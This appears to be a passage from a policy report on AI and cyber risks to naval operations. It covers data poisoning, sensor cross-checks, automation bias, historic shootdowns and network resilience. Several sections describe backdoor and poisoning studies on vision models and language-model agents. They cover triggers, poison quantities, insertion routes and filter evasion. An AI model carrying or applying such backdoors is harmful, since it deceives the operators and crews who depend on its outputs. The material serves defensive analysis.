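Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, tested a backdoor at sea. They used the *Bauza*, the Plymouth vessel later used to compare sensors, and a smaller boat with the same software for the riskier trials. If the boat lost contact with its operators, the camera model was meant to stop it for obstacles. The researchers poisoned the stored training data so that the model would misclassify any vessel showing a multicoloured flag. The model seemed normal until the flag came into view, and the paper reports that the boat then ran into the vessel.

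The trial shows that a backdoor can work outdoors, on moving water, through a camera lens, but not how reliably. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened the effect, and the researchers did not measure how distance, light and sea state changed the success rate. They also had access to the training data of a prototype with little sensor redundancy and no defences against such attacks. An intruder with the same access could also alter the validation and test images, so that the developers' own checks would count the wrong answer as correct.

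High accuracy in sonar recognition should be treated with the same caution. Du and Hong (2024), in *QiandaoEar22*, identified individual ships from underwater noise with up to 99.56 per cent accuracy. That figure measures performance on ordinary recordings, and a model with a backdoor triggered by one unusual sound could score just as well on them.

### When a second sensor helps

If a tampered camera model misses a boat, radar can expose the error by showing a track where the model detected nothing. Reifschneider calls this comparison a presence check. It does not catch the error if the model detects the boat but wrongly labels it harmless. Radar then also shows a boat, which the crew may mistake for evidence that the label is correct.

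A boat's movement can also help reveal an attack. Reifschneider took AIS records of harmless vessels approaching a coast and replaced the end of each track with a simulated attack. One check flagged speeds that were unusual for the type of vessel, and another flagged vessels closing unusually fast on the defended site. Among boats labelled recreational that ran straight in at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, the closing-rate check caught 94 to 95 per cent and the speed check caught 12 per cent.

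The two checks together also flagged 4.9 per cent of harmless approaches, and 12.3 per cent of those by recreational boats. If 100 such boats approached on a summer afternoon, about 12 would set off false alarms. An attacker could avoid both checks by approaching slowly, but would then need at least 31 minutes to cover 6 nautical miles. A late turn towards the target could cut the warning time to about a minute. The study used a fixed site, so a moving frigate would need different limits.

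In some cases, comparing sensors cannot expose the fault. A single model may read both the camera and radar data, or two models may have learned from the same poisoned examples. The tampered program may also come after the sensors, where it ranks threats. Radar and camera would then correctly agree on a contact's type, position and speed, but the program would still rank the contact last. A separate calculation of the contact's closest approach could reveal that the ranking makes no sense.

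### How many poisoned documents it takes

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. If an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that text, larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

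Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 created the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

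The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers gave finished models further training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) likewise notes in its review of the field that a small number of poisoned examples often determines whether an attack succeeds.

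A navy would worry more about a plausible but false assessment than about gibberish, which is easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German, became weaker after further training on clean text.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figure was 10.5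 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of characters in material the agent read. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and the poisoned models matched the clean ones on tests of ability.

Together, these two studies do not show that 250 documents could take over a military assistant. The 0.1 per cent used by Hu and colleagues is roughly 500,000 documents. When they used 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. They did not report results for the ordinary trigger with so few documents. The attack succeeded more often as model size increased across the three sizes they tested, but the best current models are far larger, and nobody has published an experiment of this kind on one.

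*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found, more encouragingly for defenders, that clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor planted at the previous stage. Hu and colleagues studied a different stage, behaviour and amount of poison, so both findings can be true.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public comment sections as a possible route. Developers filter out much of the text they collect, so the paper introduces a method to estimate how much injected text would remain.

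None of these experiments used a fielded combat management system. If a classifier is trained only on a navy's own recordings, the public cannot add to its training data, though a contractor or an intruder might. The opinion article Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered model poisoning in its own systems. The published experiments show that these attacks are possible, but not how often navies face them or how well they would work against a particular ship.

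### Data corruption as a military strategy

In *The Data Is the Target*, published by Lawfare on 19 November, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) argue that military reliance on AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible strategy, and that the incentive to try it is growing. They point to the US military's Maven Smart System, which has supported targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and to decision support systems in Russia, China and Israel. They add that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. If commanders base more decisions on such systems, an opponent gains more by corrupting the data. They warn that civilian users could be affected too.

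Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States poison adversaries' military AI as covert action, which under US law requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. His article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), appeared on Articles of War, a site run by West Point's Lieber Institute. He expects adversaries to do the same and considers the United States particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

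White is more worried about where poisoned data might spread, since civilian and military systems often share data. He also sees a legal gap, because the law of armed conflict generally does not govern acts committed before a conflict begins. Articles of War's *Attacking Big Data* argues that a breach of the rule against intervening in another state's affairs would depend on the outcome the poisoner intended rather than on whether the data were public or private.

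A sceptic might argue that poisoning is a poor weapon for anyone who needs a dependable result. The attacker needs access, and Conti concedes that the surest way to get it, recruiting an engineer inside the adversary's programme, is also the hardest and riskiest. The poisoned data must also be in place before training, and its effect must survive later training and last until a war starts, by which time the navy may have replaced the model.

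The attacker's largest problem is probably verification, because an attacker who cannot run the ship's model cannot find out whether the backdoor works. Conti himself says planners should claim only that corrupt data may make a misidentification statistically more likely, not that it will ensure one. As an illustration, suppose there is an even chance of success at each of four steps: the poison enters the data, it survives training, the model reaches the right ship, and the trigger works at sea. The attack then has a 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, chance of success.

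A 6 per cent chance is too low for an admiral to time an assault around, but an intelligence service that can make many inexpensive attempts over several years might accept it. Conti also argues that suspicion alone can do damage by driving an adversary back to slower human analysis. The sceptical case is strong for specialised naval classifiers, because their training data are hard to reach. It is weaker for general language models, because anyone can put text on the public web, although using that text to produce a precise military effect would still be difficult.

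### Defences and their limits

Developers can start by protecting the training data. They can record where each example came from and store a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Walter and colleagues recommend hashing training data. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the data since the hash was made, but the data may already have been false by then. Lohn (2021) explains in *Poison in the Well* that developers save time and money by using shared data sets, code and systems built by others. A navy may know little about the history of these shared resources.

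Filters can remove suspicious examples, but the few they miss can be enough for an attack to succeed. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and those with 250 succeeded. If an attacker plants 10,000, a filter that catches 90 per cent leaves 1,000, and it must catch 99 per cent to leave only 100. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was written as ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect.

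Digital signatures are a good defence against tampering with a finished model during delivery or maintenance. The developer signs the file, and the ship's computer will not load a copy changed after signing. Signatures do not protect against poisoned training, because the developer will unknowingly sign a corrupted model, just as a ship would sign an AIS report containing a spoofed position. Some file formats can also run hidden code when a computer opens the file. Walter and colleagues point to safer formats and scanning tools.

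A navy can keep some test cases secret from its supplier, so that no one there can alter the labels or prepare the model for them. But the testers still have to guess the trigger, and a close guess may not activate it. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to their triggers, the models usually behaved normally. The file-path trigger was broader and worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so a tester who included such paths could have found it.

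Testers can also search the model itself for backdoors. The method in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* looks for a pair of classes where an added pattern makes the model misclassify one as the other unusually easily. Triggers often affected classes the attacker had not chosen, which makes it harder to work out exactly what the attacker intended.

Running two classifiers makes the attacker's job harder if they really are different. Two classifiers trained on the same poisoned photographs may make the same mistake even if their designs differ. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the loss of varied judgement when people rely on shared models, which leaves nobody to notice what those models miss.

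Independent classifiers also disagree when neither has been tampered with. If two programs each sort contacts into "hostile" and "harmless" with 95 per cent accuracy and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 per cent, of contacts, and someone has to examine each one.

Drift monitoring, which tracks gradual changes in a model's accuracy or in the data it receives, can catch poisoning that degrades performance generally. A backdoor causes no such decline until its trigger appears, which may happen only once. The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but Defense Daily's *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity Is Top Priority* warns that retraining without first validating those data can make matters worse. If an opponent has been feeding a ship false contacts for a month, retraining could build those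 contacts into the ship's next model.

If the navy discovers a corrupted model, it can go back to an earlier one. Armada International's *AI's Achilles Heel* points out that the navy then has to establish which data the attacker changed and how far back the poisoning began. Suppose the navy has kept 24 monthly versions, knows the trigger, and the backdoor has remained in every version since it first appeared. The navy can then test the middle version, discard half the range and repeat, which will find the first corrupted version in at most five tests. If the navy doesn't know the trigger, all 24 versions will seem fine. The older version may also fail to recognise ships and missiles that entered service after it was trained.

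Because each of these measures can miss a backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend checking a model's actions before they take effect. Operators can limit an agent's permissions and require a person to approve risky commands, whatever prompted them. On the frigate, the captain could order that no contact inside a certain range be dismissed on a classifier's label alone. These checks work less well for advice, because a false assessment causes harm when a person accepts it, and a tired officer may approve a recommendation without scrutinizing it.

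### Research and specialist staff

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme on this problem called SABER. According to its description, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), much earlier work dealt with natural changes in operating conditions rather than with an adversary, and the risks of data poisoning are theoretical, though confirmed by research. SABER is at least a partial exception to Breaking Defense's complaint that upstream poisoning appears in research but not in budgets.

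Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or courses of action. They want the Pentagon to fund more testing, automated tools for finding tampering, and a secure data centre for running and adapting models. The 2026 defence policy law has already assigned a team to develop a standard assessment for military AI models.

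In *Cyberattack-Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Navies* (Naval War College Review, 2026), Demchak argues that defence depends above all on having the right personnel in place to build resilience into the mission, and that navies lack some of the skills they need. She proposes rubrics that match skills to systems and missions, so that a navy can decide where to send its specialists.

A rubric can help a navy use scarce experts well, but it cannot train new ones. Many of these experts would have to work ashore, because a frigate's crew can disconnect a suspect classifier but cannot inspect training data in a contractor's office or rebuild the model at sea. A supplier may have no duty to hand over its data records and earlier versions of the model after an attack unless it has already agreed to, so an expert has to be involved when the navy writes the contract.

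## Whether crews trust the right information

The officer on watch has to decide how far to rely on what the screen shows. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the source is at that moment. A crew can misjudge a source by accepting false data or rejecting true data.

A navy can measure calibration in training. If officers give a group of contacts an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, about 80 per cent should turn out to be. But if 5 per cent of AIS reports in an area are false, an officer who gives every report a 95 per cent chance of being true is well calibrated, yet trusts an opponent's forgeries as much as any other report. To tell them apart, the officer has to know which sources are failing that day, and where.

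### How doubt helps an opponent

Suppose a frigate receives 200 AIS reports, 10 of them forged. If the crew accept them all, they have 10 false contacts to deal with. If they hear that spoofing is common and ignore AIS altogether, the opponent has made 190 true reports useless by forging 10. The crew's doubt can also continue after the attack ends, because nobody tells them that the forging has stopped.

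*Military Leadership in the Age of Cognitive Warfare*, Salminen's conceptual paper from the Finnish National Defence University, lists delayed and hesitant decisions among the results an attacker may want. It gives the example of a cyberattack on a bank that is really meant to make people distrust the bank. At sea, an opponent could create similar distrust by letting a crew discover a clumsy forgery.

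Doubting a source does the most harm when the crew have no substitute for it. They lose little by ignoring AIS data about a ship that their own radar detects, but a lot by ignoring the data link that warns them of distant aircraft.

The crew can limit the damage by testing the source where they can. If 48 of 50 AIS reports from ships within radar range match a radar echo, the crew has no good reason to distrust all nearby AIS reports. The test is weaker evidence about distant ships, because an opponent could forge only the reports that the radar cannot check.

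### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian small boats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis, the ship's combat management system, had collected accurate data. The data showed the airliner above 13,000 feet and about 9 miles away when the captain fired. Its transponder was replying in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use.

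The displays were less clear. The large screen in front of the captain did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending, so he and his assistants had to look back and forth between displays. A separate indicator, used to interrogate transponders, registered a Mode II reply once or twice, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The operator had pointed the indicator at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may have come from another aircraft near the airfield. Snopes reports that the ship's consoles all showed Mode III, not Mode II as the crew remembered.

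The crew came to believe that an F-14 was descending towards them. The captain received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then one watchstander began reporting that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later the captain decided to fire. Three others supported this report, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently, and could not explain the mistake.

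Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that neither error was critical. Without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. The contact was flying towards the ship from a military airfield and did not answer warnings. Crowe concluded that the captain had acted reasonably and that Iran bore the main responsibility.

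Crowe was judging his own service, and he assessed each error separately. If two wrong clues each double the odds that a contact is hostile, together they quadruple them, even if neither would be decisive alone. He was right, though, that the captain could not have learned the pilot's intentions from accurate sensors. He also recommended redesigning the displays to separate crucial information from the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the misreading hardly mattered.

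### USS *Gettysburg*

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters in the Red Sea. The aircraft were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* after the strike group had spent hours defending itself against Houthi drones and cruise missiles. One missile destroyed the leading jet, whose crew ejected safely, and the other passed just behind the second.

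There was evidence that the jets were friendly, but not all of it was aboard the cruiser. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, reports that the leading jet was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, 5 miles ahead of the second. The leading jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.

*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the contacts were tagged "unknown" on the cruiser. The watch mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and had what the investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that two systems were working, the Link 16 data link and the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment that interrogates aircraft transponders.

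Identification friend or foe (IFF) aboard USS Gettysburg had been failing for days before the ship shot down a Navy F/A-18. Shukla counts an average of eleven faults a day in the preceding week, and five failures and resets in the last five hours that nobody reported up the chain of command. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes stale IFF data and replies that the system failed to match with tracks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar problems.

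The crew's mistake about the equipment affected how they interpreted a missing friendly reply. A missile never sends one. If a friendly aircraft's reply goes missing 1 per cent of the time, silence multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile by 1/0.01, or 100. If faults hide 30 per cent of friendly replies, silence multiplies the odds by only about 3, although the screen looks the same. These percentages are illustrative, since the public record does not give the real ones. A crew who knew about the faults could have given the silence much less weight, even without better data about the jets.

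The investigators put most of the blame on people. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025) quotes their finding that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and mentions that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, reluctance to challenge errors and poor cohesion, but does not mention the equipment. Yet a Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF fault was not confined to the *Gettysburg*, so it could have misled other crews too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

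No opponent falsified the data in either shootdown, so the two cases cannot show how often crews would notice a deliberate deception or whether better training would protect them from one. They are also a biased sample, because incidents in which a crew doubts a false alarm and holds fire are seldom investigated in such detail. They do show that a crew can form a false belief while the correct information is available on their own ship or on one nearby. An opponent could exploit that by adding a little confusion at the right moment, without forging a whole picture. Such mistakes still happen outside navies. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December 2026.

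Both cruisers fired when they should have waited, but waiting can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of her crew. The *Stark* did not fire back. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first, and the *Vincennes* was operating under those rules when she fired. Training crews only to avoid the most recent disaster may make the opposite mistake more likely.

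### What sailors say they would do

For *Batten the Hatches*, Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2026) interviewed 20 US military mariners between August 2025 and January 2026 about how they would recognise and handle a cyberattack. Fifteen belonged to the Coast Guard, four to the Navy and one to the Marine Corps. An earlier Georgia Tech study, *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (Raymaker, Pickren and colleagues, 2025), dealt mainly with merchant crews.

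Eighteen of the 20 said they would recognise an attack by obvious failures, such as equipment that stopped working. Eleven mentioned technical signs such as intrusion alarms, and only six stressed formal cross-checks between sensors. Yet 12 named navigation equipment as a major weakness, and many of the worst consequences respondents described, such as a weapon firing on a false command, would come from systems that seemed to work normally while using corrupted data.

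Sixteen of them also worked through three scenarios: a spoofed GPS position in clear weather, a loss of propulsion control in heavy traffic, and a failure of electronic navigation in a crowded channel at night. Their first steps would be sensible in almost any emergency. All but one began by making the ship safe, for instance by slowing down or heading for open water. Twelve mentioned switching to backup systems, ten would prepare the anchor, and ten would call for extra people.

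Diagnosis came later and was less certain. Fifteen would look for physical damage and ten would restart the equipment. In the spoofing scenario, only six mentioned checking the number of satellites, the signal strength or the receiver's own estimate of its accuracy. One officer would have assumed "it was anything but cyber at first". Von Brock and colleagues warn that working in this order could give an attacker more time inside the system.

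That criticism applies better to a propulsion attack than to a false position. A navigator who distrusts the GPS and steers by radar and landmarks is safe for the moment, whoever caused the error. The greater danger is that the crew don't notice the emergency, so they never start the procedure. In *Understanding Cybersecurity on a Ship* (Hale, 2026), Raymaker describes a false position so close to the true one that no alarm sounds until the ship is too close to a hazard to turn away.

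The participants' training may explain the gap. Thirteen said their training for physical threats, such as fire and flooding, was robust, while 17 said their cybersecurity training was absent, poor or a low priority. Eighteen said their cybersecurity training had not distinguished office computers from the systems that steer and propel the ship.

The sample of 20 people is too small to show how common these habits are. Six of them stressed cross-checks, but even in a random sample that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 12 and 54 per cent. The sample was not random, since half of the participants came through the researchers' professional contacts. Only four belonged to the Navy, and none could discuss classified procedures, which may include better checks.

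Interviews also record what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do on a bridge. A 2013 trial gives some evidence of behaviour. Todd Humphreys's team, invited aboard the yacht *White Rose of Drachs*, gradually replaced its GPS signals with counterfeits. No alarm sounded. The display showed the yacht drifting off course, so the crew corrected for the drift, and each correction took the yacht further from its intended track. A trial on one yacht shows only that this can happen. In a better experiment, many crews would face the same false drift in a bridge simulator while researchers recorded how long each crew took to notice it and which instrument revealed it.

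### Keeping a human in the loop

A common remedy for unreliable software is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. To stop a bad decision, that person needs independent information, enough time, enough skill and the authority to object. If each were present 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would be present about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). The odds are worse in real crises, which tend to leave less time and discourage objections at the same time.

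An officer who sees only the track the software used can catch a mistake in the software's reasoning but not a false track. The captain of the *Vincennes* depended on spoken reports from his team, and Crowe thought it impossible for him to check each one in battle. Shukla describes a case with the same weakness, in which a US Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado for a missile in March 2003 and shot it down, killing both crew. The RAF's inquiry found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture, so the human in the loop had no second view of the aircraft.

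Time was short in all three shootdowns. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than five minutes to decide, and Shukla's timeline for the *Gettysburg* leaves about a minute between the detection of the jets and the first launch. But the investigators quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough time to prevent the mistake. Human review is most useful before an urgent contact appears. The captain could do little checking in the final minute, but for hours beforehand others could have reported the IFF faults and kept count of the aircraft still in the air.

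Rank can stop a person with the right information from using it. The crew of the cruiser USS *Antietam*, which ran aground in 2017, were entitled to speak up, but the US Navy's *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Grounding of USS Antietam* found that the captain's frustration had discouraged them from passing on information that might have prevented the grounding.

The *Gettysburg* strike group used "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior countermands them. This saves time, but silence counts as consent. Air Force Times reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and that the battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The second missile had followed the first within about 40 seconds, so an objection had to be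 almost immediate to do any good. Requiring positive consent would have been safer for the jets but more dangerous if the contacts had been real missiles.

Experiments can isolate skill better than accidents can, because accident investigators learn about it only after something has gone wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from a human or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it somewhat. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short course that makes officers comfortable with a system but does not teach them how it fails could therefore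 make them more likely to trust it too much. However, the participants were members of the public and faced no real danger.

### Whether routine AI use weakens judgement

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People stay alert when a system often fails, but they stop checking one that is nearly always right and become less able to do so.

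A little arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Let *e* be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that the crew catch. The share of bad recommendations that get through is

e(1 − c)

If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the crew catch 80 per cent of its errors, they miss an error 1 per cent of the time. The same is true if a better version is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the crew stop checking it. So against ordinary errors, the better version is more dangerous only if the share of errors that the crew miss grows more than fivefold. A crew who used to catch 95 per cent, for example, would have to catch less than 75 per cent.

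An opponent can concentrate the system's errors in one attack, as with a backdoor, so that the error rate *e* is 1 during that attack and the crew's checking is the only defence left. The crew will probably stop the attack if they still catch 80 per cent of errors, but not if they have stopped checking. Zerilli's argument is therefore stronger in war than in ordinary use.

It is less clear whether routine use reduces *c*. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published in March 2026, collects recent research that supports the idea. It describes work at the Wharton business school in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". It also quotes a Princeton paper's finding that a popular chatbot's default behaviour resembled confirmatory evidence, "increasing confidence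 but bringing them no closer to the truth". The article gives no sample or effect sizes for either study. It also quotes the French admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command and told the news outlet Defense One that users must be able to criticise what AI gives them, so that a false presentation does not fool them.

Pfaff also cites a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those using a chatbot showed weaker connections between brain regions during the task. This may only mean that they were doing less of the work, and does not establish that they had lost an ability.

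The evidence from sailors is more relevant but more limited. Five of the 16 mariners who discussed the scenarios with Von Brock and colleagues were uncomfortable operating without GPS, and several thought that electronic navigation had weakened traditional skills. These are their own impressions of satellite navigation rather than AI, with no test of their skills before and after. GPS is still a reasonable precedent for AI because it was also accurate enough for long enough that crews could stop practising the alternative.

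There are reasons to doubt a general decline. Pfaff notes research suggesting that frequent task switching hurts performance without reducing people's capacity to concentrate. Horowitz and Kahn found less automation bias among people who knew more about AI than among those who knew a little, although they compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Software that sorts routine contacts could also give officers more time for doubtful ones, unless they spend that time on something else or the navy cuts the size of the watch.

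None of these studies gave naval officers false advice after they had used a decision aid for months. Until one does, the concern is plausible but has only indirect support. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that the Pentagon may have moved too fast to put monitoring in place, and without monitoring a decline could go unnoticed. Regular practice in manual methods would be an easy precaution even if the concern proved exaggerated.

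### A distress call that may be fake

*Weaponising Trust at Sea*, by Ferazza and Hurley-Smith, sets out three scenarios in which an opponent uses AI-generated voices and false AIS signals to disrupt search and rescue. The deception exploits the seafarer's duty to help people in distress, so a crew may have to respond even when they suspect a trick. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Ferazza and Hurley-Smith call for research to test them.

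The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make their ships' masters go to the rescue of people in distress as fast as possible, but only when this can reasonably be expected of them and they can do it without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. Suspected fraud does not by itself create serious danger, though a suspected ambush might.

Suppose the crew of the frigate escorting a merchant ship through the strait hears a frightened voice report a fire aboard a fishing boat 15 nautical miles away. An AIS symbol appears at that position. The frigate would take half an hour to get there at 30 knots, leaving the merchant ship alone for at least an hour.

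Let *p* be the probability that the call is genuine, *B* the number of lives the frigate could expect to save if it is, and *C* the number it could expect to lose by leaving its post if the call is a decoy. Ignoring the cost of leaving when the call is genuine, the frigate should go if

pB > (1 − p)C

With B at 10 and C at 0.5, the captain should go whenever p is above about 5 per cent. A captain who correctly judges that a call is 90 per cent likely to be false should therefore still answer it. Over ten such calls, the opponent gets nine diversions on average, even though the captain makes the right choice each time. If the diversion probably precedes an attack and C rises to 5, the threshold rises to about 33 per cent, and the same captain should stay.

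The captain may be able to avoid this choice by reducing *C*. A helicopter at 120 knots would reach the position in under eight minutes while the frigate stayed with the merchant ship. The captain could also ask the shore rescue centre whether a nearer vessel can look. Either crew could see what was there and would help a genuine casualty sooner than the frigate could.

Checking the call from a distance is less conclusive. The voice and the AIS symbol agree, but one forger could have produced both. A radio direction finder offers a separate test because it can show that the voice is coming from the shore when the boat is supposedly in the opposite direction. But where GNSS signals are being spoofed, a genuine fishing boat may unknowingly report a false position, so its call would also come from a different bearing than its AIS position. A crew that had learned to treat that mismatch as proof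 of a fake, perhaps from the opponent's earlier false calls, would leave real people in the water.

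## Working with networks that are cut or compromised

A crew that cannot tell true data from false in time may have to stop using a source and work with what is left. Degraded operation means working to a plan with fewer, older or less certain data than normal. A frigate that loses its data link is in degraded operation if it continues to escort a merchant ship using its own radar, in a way its crew have practised. If nobody has planned for the loss and the frigate cannot continue the escort, it has failed at its task, even though most of its equipment still works.

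MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, treats recovering from an attack and withstanding it as separate goals in its *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Framework*. Degraded operation covers the period from t0 to t1. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* applies the same goals to fires and floods, so a drill for working without a flooded equipment room also prepares a crew for an intruder in that room's computers. But a hacked computer, unlike a flooded one, may go on supplying data.

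### A dead link and a doubtful one

When a data link goes dead, the crew have to start the fallback, but when the link still works and they suspect an intruder, somebody has to decide whether to disconnect it. If they disconnect it, the ship would lose the link's true reports along with the false ones, and other ships would lose the reports it sends. Disconnecting also wouldn't remove false tracks that the combat management system has already accepted, or stop an intruder who has already moved to another machine.

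Waiting for proof that a data link is compromised gives the intruder more time. A middle option is to keep receiving but show the link's tracks on a separate screen, so that the software cannot merge them with the ship's own. This protects the ship's picture from false tracks, but the computer that reads the messages is still exposed to malicious code.

The captain can give orders in advance on who may disconnect which network. For example, the officer of the watch might be allowed to cut the ship's office internet connection on suspicion alone, because the ship can manage without email for a day, but need the captain's approval to cut the link that carries aircraft warnings. Without such an order, a junior officer with good reason to disconnect may lose several minutes looking for someone to approve it.

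### From the office to the engine room

A warship has office computers for email, stores and records, as well as navigation, machinery and combat networks. Engineers call the office side information technology (IT) and the systems that control physical equipment operational technology (OT). Intruders often start with the office computers. *High-tech boardings and old-school threats* (Murray, 2026) reports that the US Coast Guard found the biggest threats to American ports and waterways were often as basic as a phishing email. The US Coast Guard's *Maritime Cyber Alert* describes a ransomware group that has gained access by phishing and then moved between machines with an ordinary remote-access tool.

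An intruder on a ship's office network needs something that carries data to the engine room's network, such as a maintenance laptop, a chart update or a supplier's remote connection. In 2019 malware badly degraded the onboard network of a merchant ship bound for the Port of New York and New Jersey, according to CyberScoop's *After ‘significant’ malware attack, U.S. Coast Guard issues maritime security advisory*. The ship's essential controls were unaffected, but the crew used that network to update their electronic charts, so a single update could probably have carried the malware to the navigation equipment.

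The usual way to contain an intrusion is to separate the networks. Four networks can have six direct connections, but if the designers allow only three, the crew have only those three to watch and, if necessary, cut. A US Coast Guard rule in the Federal Register (2025) requires US-flagged commercial ships to separate IT from OT, and to log and monitor every connection between them. Owners must also keep OT off the public internet unless it needs that access to operate, and monitor suppliers' remote connections. They have until 16 July 2027 to submit their cybersecurity plans.

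Separating the office network from the machinery's control network stops an intruder from reaching the machinery, but the machinery may still be useless if the office systems fail. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the office systems of the shipping company Maersk. In the opinion article *The VL Prosperity Breach*, Martin (2026) explains that the malware halted container terminals worldwide because those systems scheduled and tracked every cargo movement, and puts the cost at $250–300 million. A warship has a similar weakness if its only record of spare parts and repairs is on an office server.

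Continuous verification means checking each user, machine and command every time, instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The Coast Guard rule partly does this by requiring separate login credentials for critical systems and limiting administrators to the access they need. An intruder with a stolen password can pass an identity check, so equipment should also test whether a command makes physical sense. For example, an engine controller could reject an order to cut the cooling while raising the speed, whoever appeared to have sent it.

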